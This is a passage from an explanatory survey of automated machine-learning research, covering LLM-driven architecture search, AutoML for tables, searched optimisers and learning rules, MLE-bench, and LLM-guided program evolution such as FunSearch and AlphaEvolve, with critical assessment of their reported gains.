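Li and colleagues keep the existing search space and supernet and change only the search strategy. One language model suggests a direction, a second turns it into specific architectures, and ordinary software tests them and returns the results. Across three large search spaces, this method beat evolutionary search by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet, with 250 evaluations instead of 1,000 or more. Where they measured the computation used for the search, it fell by a factor of 3 to 10, not counting the training of the supernet.

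They also gave a language model ten random architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and asked it to rank them without showing it their scores. The average rank correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.89, so the model put about 42 or 43 of the 45 pairs in the right order. But the benchmark's results had been public for years, so the model may have partly recalled them from its training data.

A language model that writes code freely has another problem, which *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search* calls functional entanglement. An edit meant to change one thing also changes others. The paper's system, SPARK, makes the language model choose one function of the network and then edit only that. On a single benchmark, which trains networks to imitate a standard algorithm for exploring a graph, SPARK needed 28.1 times fewer trials and improved accuracy on unfamiliar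 inputs by a relative 22.9 per cent.

Such searches can now run on a desktop computer. Gu and colleagues completed 2,000 rounds in about 18 hours on one consumer graphics card, using language models small enough to fit on it. In the best case, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.2 to 69.2 per cent. These figures are for networks trained on a single pass through the data, so they can't be compared with the 97 per cent accuracy of fully trained networks. With larger images, one of the language models produced only 13 working networks in 2,000 attempts.

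AgentNAS addresses the main weakness of older methods, which is that people had to build a search space for each new kind of task. The system, described in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), works in three phases. A language model first designs and revises a complete "seed" network in up to 160 evaluations. It then divides the seed into slots and writes alternatives for each one. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search tries combinations of these alternatives in up to 160 more evaluations.

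AgentNAS beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including some from networks that specialists had designed for the task. The original abstract of *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* called this a new state of the art and added that the seed alone beat the published results on most tasks. The revised abstract drops the phrase "state of the art", which makes sense because the older results come from papers with different training procedures.

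Jeong and colleagues tested whether better training explained the gains, as Yang's team would have suspected. They took the first network that the language model proposed and let it improve only the training, then compared this with a search over architecture and training together. The test error fell as follows:

| Task | First network | Better training only | Architecture and training |
|---|---|---|---|
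| CIFARTile (images made of four smaller photographs) | 69.64% | 57.23% | 11.20% |
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 77.32% | 68.41% | 45.08% |
| Chesseract (who wins a chess game) | 44.57% | 40.93% | 33.84% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 13.81% | 10.32% | 8.35% |
| Language (which language a text is in) | 0.32% | 0.27% | 0.85% |

Architecture matters far more on most of these tasks than it did in the DARTS space. On the language task, the search gave a worse result even though the validation error fell, which is the danger of choosing architectures by validation score.

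The conventional search in the third phase adds less. Over ten repetitions on six tasks, it gave a statistically significant improvement on three, where the average error fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. On the other three, the average error rose slightly. Random search in the slotted space also did as well as evolution, with each doing better on three tasks. The space made a larger difference. On CIFARTile, 160 random tries in the slots reached an error of 11.28 per cent, while 1,000 random tries in einspace, a much more general human-designed space, got no lower than 69.10 per cent. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports much the same for searches over mathematical programs, where changing the space helped more than using a cleverer search.

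Li and Talwalkar's finding about random search thus still holds, but a capable language model can now help design the search space. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote good seeds but defective alternatives for the slots, and the search that followed made five of the six networks worse. The tasks were also small enough for a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory, so they provide little evidence about designing large language models.

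### ASI-Arch and its critics

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a paper from July 2025, made the boldest claims for this kind of search. It presented a system called ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery. A revised version has the plainer title *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

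*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for better forms of linear attention. Language models propose a change, write the code, fix it when it crashes and analyse the results for the next round. The system first tests designs at 20 million parameters, then scales only the promising ones to 340 million and then 1.3 billion. It discards any network whose training loss is more than 10 per cent below the baseline, because such a network probably has access to the word it should be predicting.

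In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best scored 0.97 percentage points higher on average than DeltaNet, the design the search started from. Mamba2, a leading design made by people, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

Critics thought differences this small could be luck. The best of 1,773 equally good networks would score about 3.4 standard deviations above average by chance. Retraining the promising designs at larger sizes removes most of this effect, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over. But picking the best of five equally good finalists would still add about 1.2 standard deviations, so how much of the difference luck could explain depends on how much scores vary between training runs.

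Another complaint was that part of each candidate's score came from a language model's opinion of the design, which a persuasive description might sway. That opinion affected which designs reached the final benchmarks, but not their results there. The supposed scaling law was a straight line on a graph of the number of successful designs against hours of computing, from a single search.

The revised paper contains better evidence of a practical drawback. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. In the time it takes to train one of them, DeltaNet could process 21 to 48 per cent more text, which might close some of the gap.

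Xu and colleagues also had a language model trace where the ideas came from. In the top designs, it attributed 48.6 per cent to published human research, 44.8 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6 per cent to original ideas, compared with 10.4 per cent original ideas in the other designs. The best networks mostly recombined gates and convolutions, which people had used for years. People had also supplied the literature. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up on the same problem, started with about 150 entries from 100 papers. Xu and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 compile the literature instead, and the first 120 results were about as good, so people may soon not be needed for this part of the preparation.

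Other groups have since reported similar searches. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine basic components, testing models with millions of parameters and scaling up the best. When trained at 1 billion parameters, two of the 14 resulting architectures were 2.4 and 3.8 per cent more accurate than Llama 3.2.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) avoid ASI-Arch's problem with speed. They reject any design whose training steps take 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, and they train designs that need more computation on less text, so that every design uses the same total amount. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of a different scientific field, shared 80 rounds of research. Their best design adds a second, simpler memory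 to an existing form of linear attention and updates it before the main one.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the design beat three human designs in every category of test, but by small margins. It averaged 54.53 per cent on common-sense questions, against 53.90 for the best of the three, and scored 33.41 against 33.17 on finding facts in real documents. At the smaller size used for the search, it had been slightly worse than its predecessor on common sense.

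The best design from the search without the scientific profiles scored 0.54 on Liu and colleagues' combined measure, compared with 1.04 when the profiles were included. Each figure comes from a single search, so some of the difference may be chance. They also ran a search that scored designs only on predicting text, as many automated systems do. Its winner predicted the last words of stories much better than the main search's winner but was worse at answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a long text. The main search had also scored designs on those two abilities, because Liu and colleagues wanted designs that improved on different kinds of task. They point out that a score averaged over every predicted word gives little weight to the few words that decide whether an answer is right.

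## Automating the rest of machine learning

Even a well-designed network trains badly with the wrong settings. Someone also has to clean the data, choose between neural networks and other kinds of model, and decide how training updates the weights. *Automated machine learning* (AutoML) uses search to make such choices, as NAS does for architecture. Automatic tuning of settings is now routine. Searches for new learning rules have had some striking results, but people still train most models with rules designed by hand.

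### Tuning settings with few trials

Researchers call the settings they fix before training *hyperparameters*. The most important is usually the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the network barely learns. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. At an hour per training run, trying them all would take more than eleven years.

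*Bayesian optimisation* needs far fewer trials because it uses the earlier results to choose the next one:

1. It tries a few settings, often at random, and records their scores.
2. It fits a statistical model, the *surrogate*, which predicts a score for every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The predictions are most certain close to settings already tried.
3. It uses a formula, the *acquisition function*, to work out how much each untried setting is worth testing.
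4. It tests the best one, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, which *Simple and Scalable Parallelized Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives as

∫ max(*y*\* − *y*, 0) *p*(*y* | *x*) d*y*

where *y*\* is usually the lowest error so far and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability, according to the surrogate, that setting *x* will produce error *y*. Suppose the lowest error so far is 5.0 per cent. The surrogate predicts 4.9 per cent for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5.2 per cent for setting B, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.11 points for A and 0.31 for B. The search therefore tries B, which will probably turn out worse than the current best but could turn out much better.

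*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for problems with fewer than 20 settings where each trial takes minutes or hours. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) traces its popularity to a 2012 experiment on CIFAR-10, in which it cut a small network's error by about three percentage points compared with an expert's settings. DeepMind also used it to tune its Go program before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. According to *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), this tuning raised the program's win rate in self-play games from 50 to 66.5 per cent.

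Language models have not made classical methods of tuning hyperparameters obsolete. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares the two on tuning a small language model with a fixed amount of computation. The classical methods did better when both chose from the same list of settings. Letting the language models edit the training code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with leading models of early 2026, which had trouble keeping track of the search across trials. A hybrid that gave a language model the internal state of a classical method did best, outperforming either approach alone even when its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters.

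### AutoML for tables

Businesses keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or payment. An AutoML system for such data takes a table and the name of the column to predict, and returns a working model. AutoGluon, which Amazon released in 2020, relies more on combining many models than on finding perfect settings. It trains decision trees, neural networks and other models, feeds their predictions into a second layer of models, and looks for the mixture with the lowest error on data held back from training.

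TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs, makes predictions about a new table without training on it. Its developers trained a transformer on a very large number of artificial tables, each with some answers hidden. Given a new table, the transformer reads the rows with known answers and predicts the rest in a single pass. This shifts the human work to the program that generates the artificial tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists eight changes to that program. One adds better examples of rapid oscillations, which the earlier version had struggled with.

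The benchmark *TabArena* compares these systems on 51 real tables using Elo ratings, as in chess. A system with a 200-point lead over another wins about three in four comparisons between them. The ratings below come from *TabFM-Auto* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led paper whose own system comes first.

| System | Predicting categories | Predicting numbers |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), tuned and combined | 1362 | 1429 |
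| Coding agent, free to build any model | 1472 | 1615 |
| AutoGluon 1.5, four hours per table | 1665 | 1851 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1638 | 1863 |
| TabFM, Google's network of the same kind | 1769 | 2046 |
| TabFM-Auto, best version | 1966 | 2513 |

TabFM-Auto leaves TabFM unchanged and has a coding agent rewrite the code that prepares its data and adjusts its predictions. On a table of aircraft wing noise data, the agent used the column names to add standard aerodynamics formulas, and the error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. On tables whose columns described real quantities, the error fell by 7 to 8 per cent on average, compared with 2 to 3 per cent on tables with anonymous or generic columns.

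The coding agent in the second row of the table had the same six hours as TabFM-Auto and could build any model that didn't use TabFM, but it did slightly worse overall than AutoGluon 1.3, an older version. More freedom made the search harder, as it did for AgentNAS's general-purpose rival. TabFM-Auto's ratings may be slightly too high, because its agent searched once per table, using rows that later served as test data in every test but one. It still came first on the one test without this overlap.

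*Beyond IID* (2026) shows how much is left to people. A bank that wants to catch fraud in new payments should test its model on payments made after those in the training data, because a random selection would make the model look better than it is. An investigator looking for past fraud in the same table should use a random selection. The right choice depends on what the model is for, and no system can work that out from the table alone. The benchmark's 142 datasets were also chosen by hand from 1,128 candidates, after an attempt to automate the work with agents had limited success.

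*Beyond IID* found that pretrained networks such as TabPFN did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but that tuned trees and conventional neural networks beat them on larger tables. The pretrained networks also lost on tasks such as predicting results for a hospital that was not in the training data. TabPFN-3 was among those that fell far behind on the large tables, although Prior Labs reports that it beats trees tuned for eight hours on up to a million rows. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different tables. Prior Labs used 13, all with at most 200 columns, and *Beyond IID* used 22 of its own. Commercial rivalry can't explain the disagreement, because the teams share members.

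### AutoML-Zero

All these systems take the rule for adjusting weights as given. The usual rule is *gradient descent*, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A procedure called *backpropagation* works out those directions one layer at a time. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve such a rule from basic mathematics.

A candidate consists of three short programs that share a memory. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict reads an example and writes an answer. Learn receives the correct answer and can change anything in the memory. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on new ones and measures the error. The programs use 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by high school, and left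 out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

Good candidates are extremely rare in this search space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method, and for slightly harder tasks as few as one in a trillion did. At the search's top speed of 10,000 programs a second, one processor core would need about three years to try a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. In the DARTS space, by contrast, random search did almost as well as any other method.

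The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation. This depended heavily on what the researchers supplied. They used a small two-layer network to produce the answers in the training data, so they knew that such a network could solve the task. They allowed only the operations it needs and fixed the length of each program to match the known solution. When the score came from a single task, the evolved program had the right weights written into it. Evolution produced code that learned the weights only when candidates had to solve many tasks, up to a hundred. That code was still only approximately right, because its update to the second layer depends on whether each unit in the first layer is active but not on how strongly.

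A second experiment removed most of this help. It allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, let programs vary in length, and scored them on how well they told two classes of CIFAR-10 image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved method beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The best evolved method reached 84.06 per cent accuracy on full-sized images, against 82.22 per cent for the two-layer network. It used several techniques researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and scaling every gradient to the same length.

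AutoML-Zero did discover a learning method from basic parts, but the baseline it beat was weak. Its search space could not express convolutions, which good image networks of the time relied on. Researchers didn't have to propose the learning method themselves, but they had to study the evolved code by hand to find out which numbers acted as settings before they could tune it for other tasks.

### VeLO and Lion

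Later searches focused on the *optimiser*, the part of a learning method that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The standard optimisers for large models have been Adam, which people designed in 2014, and its later variant AdamW.

In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google published VeLO, which replaces the formula for updating a model's weights with neural networks. A tiny network reads each weight's recent gradients and outputs a change to that weight, while a larger network adjusts how the tiny networks behave in each part of the model. Training VeLO on thousands of tasks took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for more than 330 years. Without any tuning, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate on about half of 83 test tasks. Metz and colleagues acknowledged that it worked less well on models much larger than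 those it had trained on.

Fady Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently in 2023 on a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. They found that it was no faster than its rivals and did not reliably reach better results. It also had a critical setting that needed tuning for each problem. Such networks now take less computing to train. In 2025 Abhinav Moudgil and colleagues trained one called Celo in 24 GPU-hours and reported that it beat tuned conventional optimisers on unfamiliar tasks.

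Lion (2023), also from Google, came from a search over readable programs. Xiangning Chen and colleagues started evolution from AdamW, scored the candidates on small tasks, and checked the promising ones on larger tasks to filter out those that worked only at small scale. The winning program contained redundant lines, which people removed. In the simplified version, each weight *w* has a gradient *g* and a running average of past gradients *m*:

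- *c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*
- *w* becomes *w* − η(sign(*c*) + λ*w*)
- *m* becomes 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here η is the learning rate and λ slowly shrinks the weights. The sign function returns only 1, 0 or −1, so apart from the shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount however large its gradient is. For example, if *m* is 0.2 and *g* is −1, *c* is 0.08 and the weight goes down by a full step, although the latest gradient alone would have pushed it up. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

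Chen and colleagues reported that Lion needed up to five times less computation to pretrain image classifiers. But in independent tests on language models, Jean Kaddour and colleagues found in 2023 that Lion had no advantage over a well-tuned baseline with the same computing budget, and Rosie Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that Lion, Adam and two other optimisers performed about equally well. People designed Muon, the new optimiser that has since made the most headway against AdamW. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

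### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning leaves more of the learning rule open to search, because designers also have to decide what the learning program, or agent, should predict. Most methods have it predict future reward. In DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, the agent also produces several outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network, which serves as the learning rule, uses what happened next to set a target for every output. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

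DeepMind trained the rule by running many agents in different games and adjusting the rule to raise their scores. On the 57 Atari games used for this training, the rule beat all the published human-designed rules in the comparison, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system. It also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that is a better test because they weren't used in training. A version trained on 103 environments did even better on some unfamiliar tasks.

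This is the strongest evidence so far that a search can produce a better learning rule than people have designed. But people fixed the meaning of some outputs, including a conventional estimate of the reward each action will bring, and wrote all the games. DeepMind also ran the comparisons itself, though it has published the code and the trained rule for others to test.

### The Hyper Algorithm Design Agent

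Coding agents can now write such systems directly. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies them to optimisers that search for the lowest point of an unknown function by testing points, with a small neural network adjusting the search as it runs. A "task agent" edits the optimiser's code, and a "hyper agent" rewrites both the task agent's instructions and its own. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 100 rounds.

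The score for a test function is how much of the distance from the starting value to the best possible value the optimiser covers, as a share of the whole. The evolved optimiser averaged 0.967, compared with 0.883 for the simple version it started from and 0.894 for the best rival. The paper's claim of a 121.7 per cent improvement is much less meaningful, because it measures both methods against the worst baseline, which scored 0.834. The evolved optimiser beats that baseline by 0.133 and the best rival beats it by 0.060, so the evolved optimiser's lead is about 122 per cent larger.

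Yu and colleagues kept the 16 test functions out of the neural network's training but scored every new version of the code on them, so the agents' search could adapt to those functions. The team reports that the result also held on other problems, including planning flight paths for drones, which is better evidence. The largest late improvement came after the hyper agent prompted the task agent to add local search using other optimisers, with established methods as examples. As with ASI-Arch, much of the progress came from combining already published ideas.

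### Agents in data-science competitions

OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) tests whether agents can do the whole job of a machine-learning engineer. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent gets the task, the data and the scoring rule, and normally has 24 hours with one GPU. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) explains that the tasks come in three levels of difficulty, from those that take a person under two hours to those that take more than ten.

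*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes how the benchmark splits each competition's original training data into new training and test sets. The benchmark compares the agent's score with those of the original human entrants and awards medals under Kaggle's rules. In a competition with 2,000 teams, a gold medal requires finishing in the top 14 and a bronze in the top 10 per cent.

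*ScienceFlow* (2026) gives a medal rate of 16.9 per cent for the original baseline, an agent called AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview, and 63 to 65 per cent for several newer systems, some of which used only half the time. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports medals on 17 of the 22 easiest tasks, or 77.3 per cent, collected over several phases in which the system reused skills from earlier ones. The benchmark's code grades the entries, but developers run the systems themselves, and not all in the same way. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard because its figures come from a single pass through the tasks, while the leaderboard averages repeated runs.

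Medals are also a noisy measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), one task accounts for 17 of the 31 gold medals. One system won gold twice as often as another (11.8 per cent of the time against 5.9), but it submitted a valid solution in fewer runs (78.4 per cent against 96.1) and ranked about ten percentiles lower on average.

The rise from 17 to about 65 per cent is too large to be noise, but it does not mean that agents would beat most Kaggle entrants in a live contest. The agents can use models and techniques published after the competitions ended, and many winning solutions are public. Some systems also prepare on similar problems, as the one in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) did with 407 other Kaggle competitions. Most importantly, the competition organisers had already decided what to predict, collected the data and chosen the scoring rule, so MLE-bench mainly measures progress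 against the limit of labour.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune made the most ambitious case for automating all of this in a 2019 paper on "AI-generating algorithms". In the usual approach, he wrote, researchers discover the parts of an intelligent system one by one and then have to fit them together. He proposed that a search should instead learn the architecture and the learning rule, and generate the environments in which agents train. His main argument was that hand-designed parts of AI systems, such as the features that image software once looked for, have tended to give way to learned ones as computing power grew. He also pointed out, as Chalmers and Moravec had, that evolution has already produced general intelligence.

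Architecture search is the part most used in practice, but it has mostly refined designs that people supplied, and people designed the transformer. The search for learning rules is at an earlier stage. DiscoRL shows that a search can find rules that beat human-designed ones in games, but the largest language models still train with optimisers that people wrote. Both parts also depend on the third, training environments, since DiscoRL's rule improved when it trained in more of them.

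Clune thought generating environments was the least studied part. His group's POET, from 2019, evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved a walker to another course when it did better there than that course's current walker. Some walkers mastered courses that could not be solved by training on them from scratch. But POET could vary only a few features, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so it could not invent new kinds of obstacle, such as a door.

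Language and video models have since removed much of that restriction. OMNI-EPIC (2024), which Clune co-wrote, uses a language model to write the code for new environments, and DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates explorable worlds from a text description. These worlds don't come with a score. When DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 practised without human demonstrations, a Gemini model set its tasks and estimated its rewards, so what the agent learned depended on how accurate those estimates were.

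## Language models as the source of mutations

A language model can write training environments, as in OMNI-EPIC, and it can also make the mutations in genetic programming, generating the changes that earlier systems made at random. Because the model was trained on code that people wrote, most of its edits produce programs that run, and a single edit can change several parts of a program consistently. The search then depends on human programming in a new way, through the model's training data.

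### Evolution through Large Models

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues used a small language model trained on changes that programmers had saved to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each change comes with a short message describing it. Given a file and a message, the model predicts the change, so a message such as "Changed parameters in make_walker function" works as a request for a mutation.

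Their first test used a program that checks whether the number of 1s among four binary digits is odd. They put up to five bugs in it, four wrong variable names and one wrong number, and a single mutation had to fix them all. Random mutation never fixed all five in 100,000 tries, but the model could. The model's success rate hardly fell as the number of wrong names grew, because they were all the same kind of mistake, but it did fall when the wrong number was added as the fifth bug.

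The test slightly understates what random mutation can do, since a real run could fix the bugs one at a time if its scoring gave partial credit.

The main experiment evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots out of masses and springs. It used MAP-Elites, a method that keeps an *archive* of earlier candidates from which the search can branch again. The archive was a grid with 12 divisions each for a robot's height, width and mass, or 1,728 cells. At each step the search picked a robot from the grid, had the model edit its program, and measured how far the new robot walked. The new robot took the cell for its size and mass if that cell was empty or held a robot that walked less far. A tall robot that walks poorly can therefore stay in the archive even when shorter ones walk farther, and its descendants may walk well.

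From most of the starting programs, about a million edits filled nearly the whole grid, although the model had never seen such robots in training. People still wrote the starting programs. Lehman and colleagues also found that the model made better edits when the commands for building a robot looked more like ordinary Python. Training it further on the edits that had entered the archive improved it greatly.

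### FunSearch

Language models also produce plausible but false statements, which is a serious problem in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues addressed this in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by pairing a model with an evaluator that runs every program the model writes. Google DeepMind published their system, FunSearch, in December 2023.

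One problem given to FunSearch was to find the largest possible set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. People wrote a program that adds points one by one and skips any that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that decides the order in which the program tries points. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known set had 496.

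DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one Python function of 10 to 20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Candidates needed | millions | thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many AI chips at once |
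| Effect of a stronger language model | none | better results |
| Scores it can optimise | one | several |

The drop from millions of candidates to thousands matters most when testing is slow. At an hour per test, one machine would take 114 years to test a million candidates and six weeks to test a thousand.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

A tutorial from Google uses the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles can be of any size but can't overlap, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The user starts with a program that solves the problem badly, in this case by arranging the circles in rings, and puts marker comments around the part that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluator, which checks that the arrangement is legal and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve then does the following:

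1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's description of the problem. The user can add equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each consisting of an exact passage of the parent and its replacement. A fast model supplies many of the ideas, and a stronger, slower one supplies occasional better ones.
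4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, usually on easy tests first so that bad programs drop out early.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database and returns to step 1.

The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with *islands*, separate populations that only occasionally exchange programs. Both keep one successful design from taking over.

The evolved program can either write out the circles' positions directly or search for good ones. For many of the mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved search programs. Each one received the best arrangement so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at making small adjustments.

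Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time. Results got worse when they removed the evolution, the background information in the prompt, the freedom to change the whole file, or the stronger language model. Without evolution, the system gave the model the same starting program every time. This comparison shows that building on earlier results works better than repeatedly editing a crude first attempt. It doesn't show that evolution works better than asking a good model for complete programs from scratch.

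### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 49. The saving grows when the method is nested, so that each entry in a matrix is itself a block of numbers. With five levels of nesting, it multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices using 48⁵ multiplications, about 10 per cent fewer than 49⁵. Earlier methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but they can't be nested this way.

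AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent, and evolved a better version of it. In the example that Novikov and colleagues describe, this took 15 mutations. Some added random noise to help the program escape local optima, and others pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator rounded the numbers before checking them, so the resulting methods are exact. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix, including a reduction from 93 to 90 multiplications for 4 × 5 by 5 × 6. It only matched the records of 23 for 3 × 3 and 93 for 5 × 5.

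The original 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method is unattractive for ordinary matrices. A catalogue at the University of Lille lists a later variant, by Dumas and others, that also needs 48 multiplications but doesn't use complex numbers. Anyone can check either method with algebra, without having to trust Google.

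### More than fifty open problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Many of the matched constructions may already be the best possible, in which case no search could improve them. The percentages also depend on which problems the team chose, and the method suits problems whose solutions a computer can score quickly.

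The improvements vary a lot in size. For the 26 circles, the sum of the radii rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. One bound in a problem set by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one; the previous record was 592. These are real discoveries, and other people can verify the published constructions. Showing that no better constructions exist would take a proof. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist outside Google who reviewed the system, counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

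A larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, covers 67 problems. It found that formulating a problem better or telling the system about a relevant theorem could determine whether the search improved on a known bound or got stuck.

Google DeepMind says that most of its original experiments took hours to set up. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. Both accounts could be true, because a first evaluator may be quick to write but reward the wrong thing, as Layzell's did when it rewarded a radio.

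### Google's savings and Amdahl's law

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system, lists several uses inside the company. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by making a matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster. Another kernel, for attention, now runs up to 32.5 per cent faster.

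The 1 per cent saving is so small because, as with Brodsky's kernels, the faster operation is only part of the whole run. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967. If a part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3 per cent, of its former time, which saves 18.7 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 5.3 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about 5 per cent. A second 23 per cent speed-up would save about 0.8 per cent of the original run time, because the kernel would already be taking less time. Brooks's formula for accidental difficulties, 1/(1 − *a*), is the same law with *s* set to infinity.

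Converting the attention figure into a total saving requires knowing what share of a model's running time the kernel takes. If it took a fifth, a 32.5 per cent speed-up would save about 5 per cent of the total.

Google measured all of these savings itself, and outsiders can't check them without access to its data centres. The company has a commercial interest in the numbers, although they are modest enough to be believable. A faster kernel also helps to train the models that propose AlphaEvolve's next edits, but a saving of 1 per cent does little to speed up later improvements.

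In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported wider use:

- The system is now a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips.
- In Spanner, Google's database, it cut the amount of extra data written to storage by 20 per cent.
- It found better rules for managing a cache in two days, where people had previously needed months.
- It helped a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors make 30 per cent fewer mistakes in detecting genetic variants.
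- For power grids, the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution rose from 14 to over 88 per cent.

An executive at PacBio, which makes sequencing machines, vouches for the DNA result in the same post, but PacBio is a partner, so this is not an independent test. Kohli and Vahdat make clear in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that the power-grid result comes from simulations.

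Google also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 per cent, saving over 15,000 kilometres a year. If both of FM Logistic's figures describe the same routes, those routes totalled only about 144,000 kilometres a year, probably a small part of such a large company's transport. The post doesn't describe the starting programs, and a large gain is much easier to get from code that nobody had tuned carefully.

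Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). When Davis wrote his review, nobody outside Google could use the system, so independent tests should now be easier. Customers still have to supply a description of their own problem, a working program and an evaluator (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). The add-ons that let coding assistants run AlphaEvolve are more limited than the original system. According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, they handle only Python, and Google has tested them on only one section of code at a time.

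### Does the evolution matter?

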